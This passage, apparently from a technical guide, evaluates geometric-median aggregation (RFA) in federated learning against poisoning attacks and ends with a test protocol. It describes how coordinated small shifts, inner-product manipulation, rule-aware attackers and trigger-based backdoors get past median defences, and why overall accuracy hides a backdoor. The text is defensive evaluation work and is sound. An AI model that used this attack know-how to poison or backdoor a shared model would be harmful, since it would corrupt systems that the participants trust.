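*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* reports another result that calls for an implementation check. In one of its attacks on CIFAR-10, half of the corrupted clients reverse their gradients and the other half send randomly altered parameters. With 10% of clients corrupted, RFA reached 59.0% accuracy and FedAvg 72.0%. With 20% corrupted, RFA's accuracy rose to 65.0%, an increase that the robustness theory gives no reason to expect.

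### Small coordinated shifts

The attack in "A Little Is Enough" keeps the corrupted updates within the spread of the honest ones. All corrupted clients send the same vector, the average update with each coordinate shifted slightly, in proportion to how much the clients' updates differ in that coordinate. This is the case of identical nearby updates in the simple model above.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* tested this attack on a three-layer network for handwritten digits. It split 200 clients into ten groups and gave each group 90% of the examples of one digit. The table compares accuracy, in percent, with $\alpha R/\sqrt{1-2\alpha}$, the largest shift of the median that the simple model allows.

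| Corrupted share | Largest shift of the median | FedAvg | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.11R$ | 90.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | $0.26R$ | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| 30% | $0.47R$ | 86.9 | 82.3 |
| 40% | $0.89R$ | 84.2 | 55.5 |

FedAvg did better at every level of corruption, and the gap widened as the model predicts. There is no run without attackers, but FedAvg's 90.1% accuracy at 10% corruption suggests that its accuracy without them would have been at least about 90%.

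Under these attacks, the aggregate stays within a bounded distance of the honest updates, as the median guarantees, but the harm builds up over repeated rounds. After 100 rounds, errors of equal size in random directions typically add up to ten times a single error, while errors in a constant direction add up to 100 times. The attack moves every coordinate the same way in each round, so its direction changes little. As the model gets worse, the honest gradients oppose the shift, and training settles where the two cancel, which may be far from a good model.

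In *inner-product manipulation*, corrupted clients send a negative multiple of the average honest gradient. If the aggregate then points more than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, the step makes the model worse, even if the aggregate is close to the honest updates. Late in training, a small shift is enough to cause this, because the average honest gradient is short while the differences between clients remain.

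In the tests by Benjamin and colleagues, the corrupted clients sent −1.3 times the average of the honest updates. With two corrupted clients out of five, the plain average of all updates is only 8% as long as the honest average. This rises to 23% with two out of six and 34% with two out of seven. FedAvg's scores also rise, from 0.02 to 0.53 to 0.90, although the tasks differ too.

The median did better than FedAvg on CIFAR-10 but worse on the other two tasks. An unfinished solver is unlikely to be the cause, since it was allowed up to 100 iterations. The median may have done worse because this attack can move it farther than it moves the average. In the simple model with two of seven clients corrupted, this happens if honest updates differ from their average by more than 1.5 times the length of that average. Such differences are plausible when a pre-trained model needs only small changes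 and the clients come from different regions.

### Attackers who know the rule

An attacker who knows the rule can compute the aggregate in advance and choose the update that does the most damage. In the "optimised" column of the table above, the attackers saw every honest gradient and adjusted the strength of their attack to the rule in use. RFA with three iterations collapsed on all three tasks. With more iterations, it kept a score of 0.78 on the satellite images and 0.36 on the skin images, but collapsed on CIFAR-10, where 40% of the clients were corrupted.

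All of this is consistent with the guarantee. At 40% corruption, Minsker's bound allows the median to be up to 1.34 times as far from the honest average as the farthest honest update, and an informed attacker can choose both the distance and the direction. With so few clients, averaging also does little to reduce the noise in honest updates.

An attacker who knows the rule also knows its settings, and can exploit it more if the solver stops before converging or a corrupted client has a large weight. RFA with secure averaging also helps the attacker a little, because it sends each intermediate estimate to all clients, including the corrupted ones.

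An attack designed against a different defence can also hurt a median. Tripathi and colleagues designed one against defences that flag updates outside the usual directions of training. Its updates mostly follow those directions while steering the model towards a bad result. It lowered the model's accuracy from 57.8% to 39.6% under the geometric median, but only from 51.7% to 51.0% under Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that lie close to their neighbours. An operator should therefore also test a median against attacks designed for other defences.

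### Backdoors

A *backdoor* makes a model give the answer the attacker chose on a few inputs, such as photographs with a certain sticker, while it works normally on everything else. The attacker creates it by training on such inputs with false labels.

Some backdoor attacks multiply the corrupted update by the number of clients, so that it replaces the whole model when the server averages the updates. A geometric median with a sound solver stops these attacks, but an attacker who knows the server uses it would not scale up the update.

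The guarantee gives little protection against that version. It limits the distance between the aggregate and the honest updates, but a backdoor may need only a small change in parameters that barely affect predictions on ordinary inputs. If 10% of clients shift their otherwise ordinary updates by $0.1R$ towards the backdoor, the median moves by about $0.01R$ in each round, as the mean would. Honest clients have no examples with the trigger, so their training does not directly penalize the backdoor. If nothing else reverses the change, it reaches about $R$ after 100 rounds.

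Measuring overall accuracy will not reveal a backdoor. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, a backdoor that always works lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A test has to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* tested RFA against what it calls a backdoor. The corrupted clients put a black square in the middle of their images and gave these images random labels. With 40% of clients corrupted and 90% of each class in one group, RFA reached 59.0% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images and FedAvg reached 55.9%. Because the labels were random, the attack had no target label whose success rate could be measured, so the experiment tests resistance to bad data rather than to a backdoor.

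Tripathi and colleagues tested a backdoor attack that used a trigger with a target label. With the geometric median, the model's accuracy was 57.5%, almost the same as the 57.8% without attackers. Accuracy could stay this close whether or not the backdoor was blocked. They write that rules of this kind reduce backdoors without removing them, but they give no attack success rates. Neither test shows whether a geometric median blocks backdoors.

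García-Márquez and colleagues use a better design for this purpose. They add a white square to a corner of the image, use one fixed target label, and measure performance on images with the square separately from normal accuracy.

### Why benchmarks disagree

Two recent benchmarks tested the geometric median on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients corrupted. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first four columns of results are from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, which used a four-layer convolutional network and 200 clients, and put 60% or 90% of each class in one group. The last column is from Tripathi and colleagues, who used a small convolutional network and sampled ten of 100 clients per round. Most of their clients held only a few classes.

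| Attack | RFA, 60% | FedAvg, 60% | RFA, 90% | FedAvg, 90% | Geometric median, ten per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 57.8 |
| Wrong labels | 69.7 | 67.6 | 57.8 | 54.9 | 57.1 |
| Reversed gradients | 65.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 52.1 |
| Backdoor | 73.0 | 72.9 | 64.0 | 63.2 | 57.5 |

The last column averages accuracy over all rounds, including the poor early ones, so its values can't be compared with those in the other columns. It also has no FedAvg result for comparison. The tests disagree widely on reversed gradients, which lowered the median's accuracy by six points in one test and to chance level in another.

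The choice of corrupted clients probably explains much of this. The benchmark with 200 clients corrupts whole groups. At a 20% share, the two corrupted groups hold 64% of the examples of two classes in the milder setting and 91% in the stronger one. Honest clients then have few examples of those classes to correct the damage. The corrupted updates also resemble each other, which makes them more effective against a median. Tripathi and colleagues draw new clients in each round, so every class is likely to appear repeatedly among honest clients.

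In the stronger setting of the benchmark with 200 clients, FedLAW reached 64.4% under reversed gradients, so the honest clients still had enough data to learn from. RFA's collapse was therefore caused mostly by the attack, not by the loss of the corrupted clients' data.

Attacks with the same name can also differ. The geometric median lost only 1.4 points under "min-max" in Tripathi and colleagues' test, but RFA collapsed under "min-max" in Benjamin and colleagues' test. Tripathi's version uses a fixed multiple of the honest updates' spread, while Benjamin's adapts to the rule in every round and was tested at 29% to 40% corruption instead of 20%.

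### A minimum test protocol

An operator can use these steps once the code has passed the implementation checks.

1. **Measure the cost without attackers.** Train with FedAvg and with the median, using the same clients, starting model and number of rounds. Compare accuracy for each client and class as well as overall. In Benjamin and colleagues' tests, the median cost nothing on CIFAR-10 but 0.10 in F1 score on the skin images.
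2. **Leave the attackers out.** Train again without the clients that will be corrupted, and keep everything else the same. As in Malkani's hospital study, this separates attack damage from the cost of losing those clients' data.
3. **Run one attack of each kind.** Use a very large outlier, an identical small shift, reversed gradients, wrong labels and a backdoor with its own success rate. Run FedAvg under the same attacks, because an average may do better.
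4. **Add an attacker who knows the rule.** Give this attacker the weights, the starting point, the smoothing parameter, the number of iterations and the honest updates. Let it choose the strength and direction of its attack by trying several and keeping the most harmful.
5. **Vary who is corrupted.** Choose the corrupted clients at random in some runs. In others, corrupt the largest clients, or those that hold most of one class. Test at the highest share of the weight that the system is supposed to tolerate.
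6. **Train for as long as the real system will.** Record accuracy throughout and report the final value. Small shifts take time to do harm, and the best accuracy reached during training hides a later collapse.
7. **Repeat everything with at least five seeds.** Use the same seeds for every rule, so that the rules face the same data splits and client samples.

The last step matters because many reported differences are small. In the table above, RFA beat FedAvg by 2.1 points in the milder wrong-label setting. With five runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points, about half the difference itself.

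The protocol takes 16 training runs per seed, because each of the two rules needs one clean run, one run without the attackers and six runs under attack. Five seeds take 80 runs, not counting the trials in which the informed attacker tunes its attack or the repeats with different corrupted clients. If that is too much computation, the operator can make the first comparison on a smaller model, then repeat the clean run, the run without the attackers and the most harmful attack on the real model.
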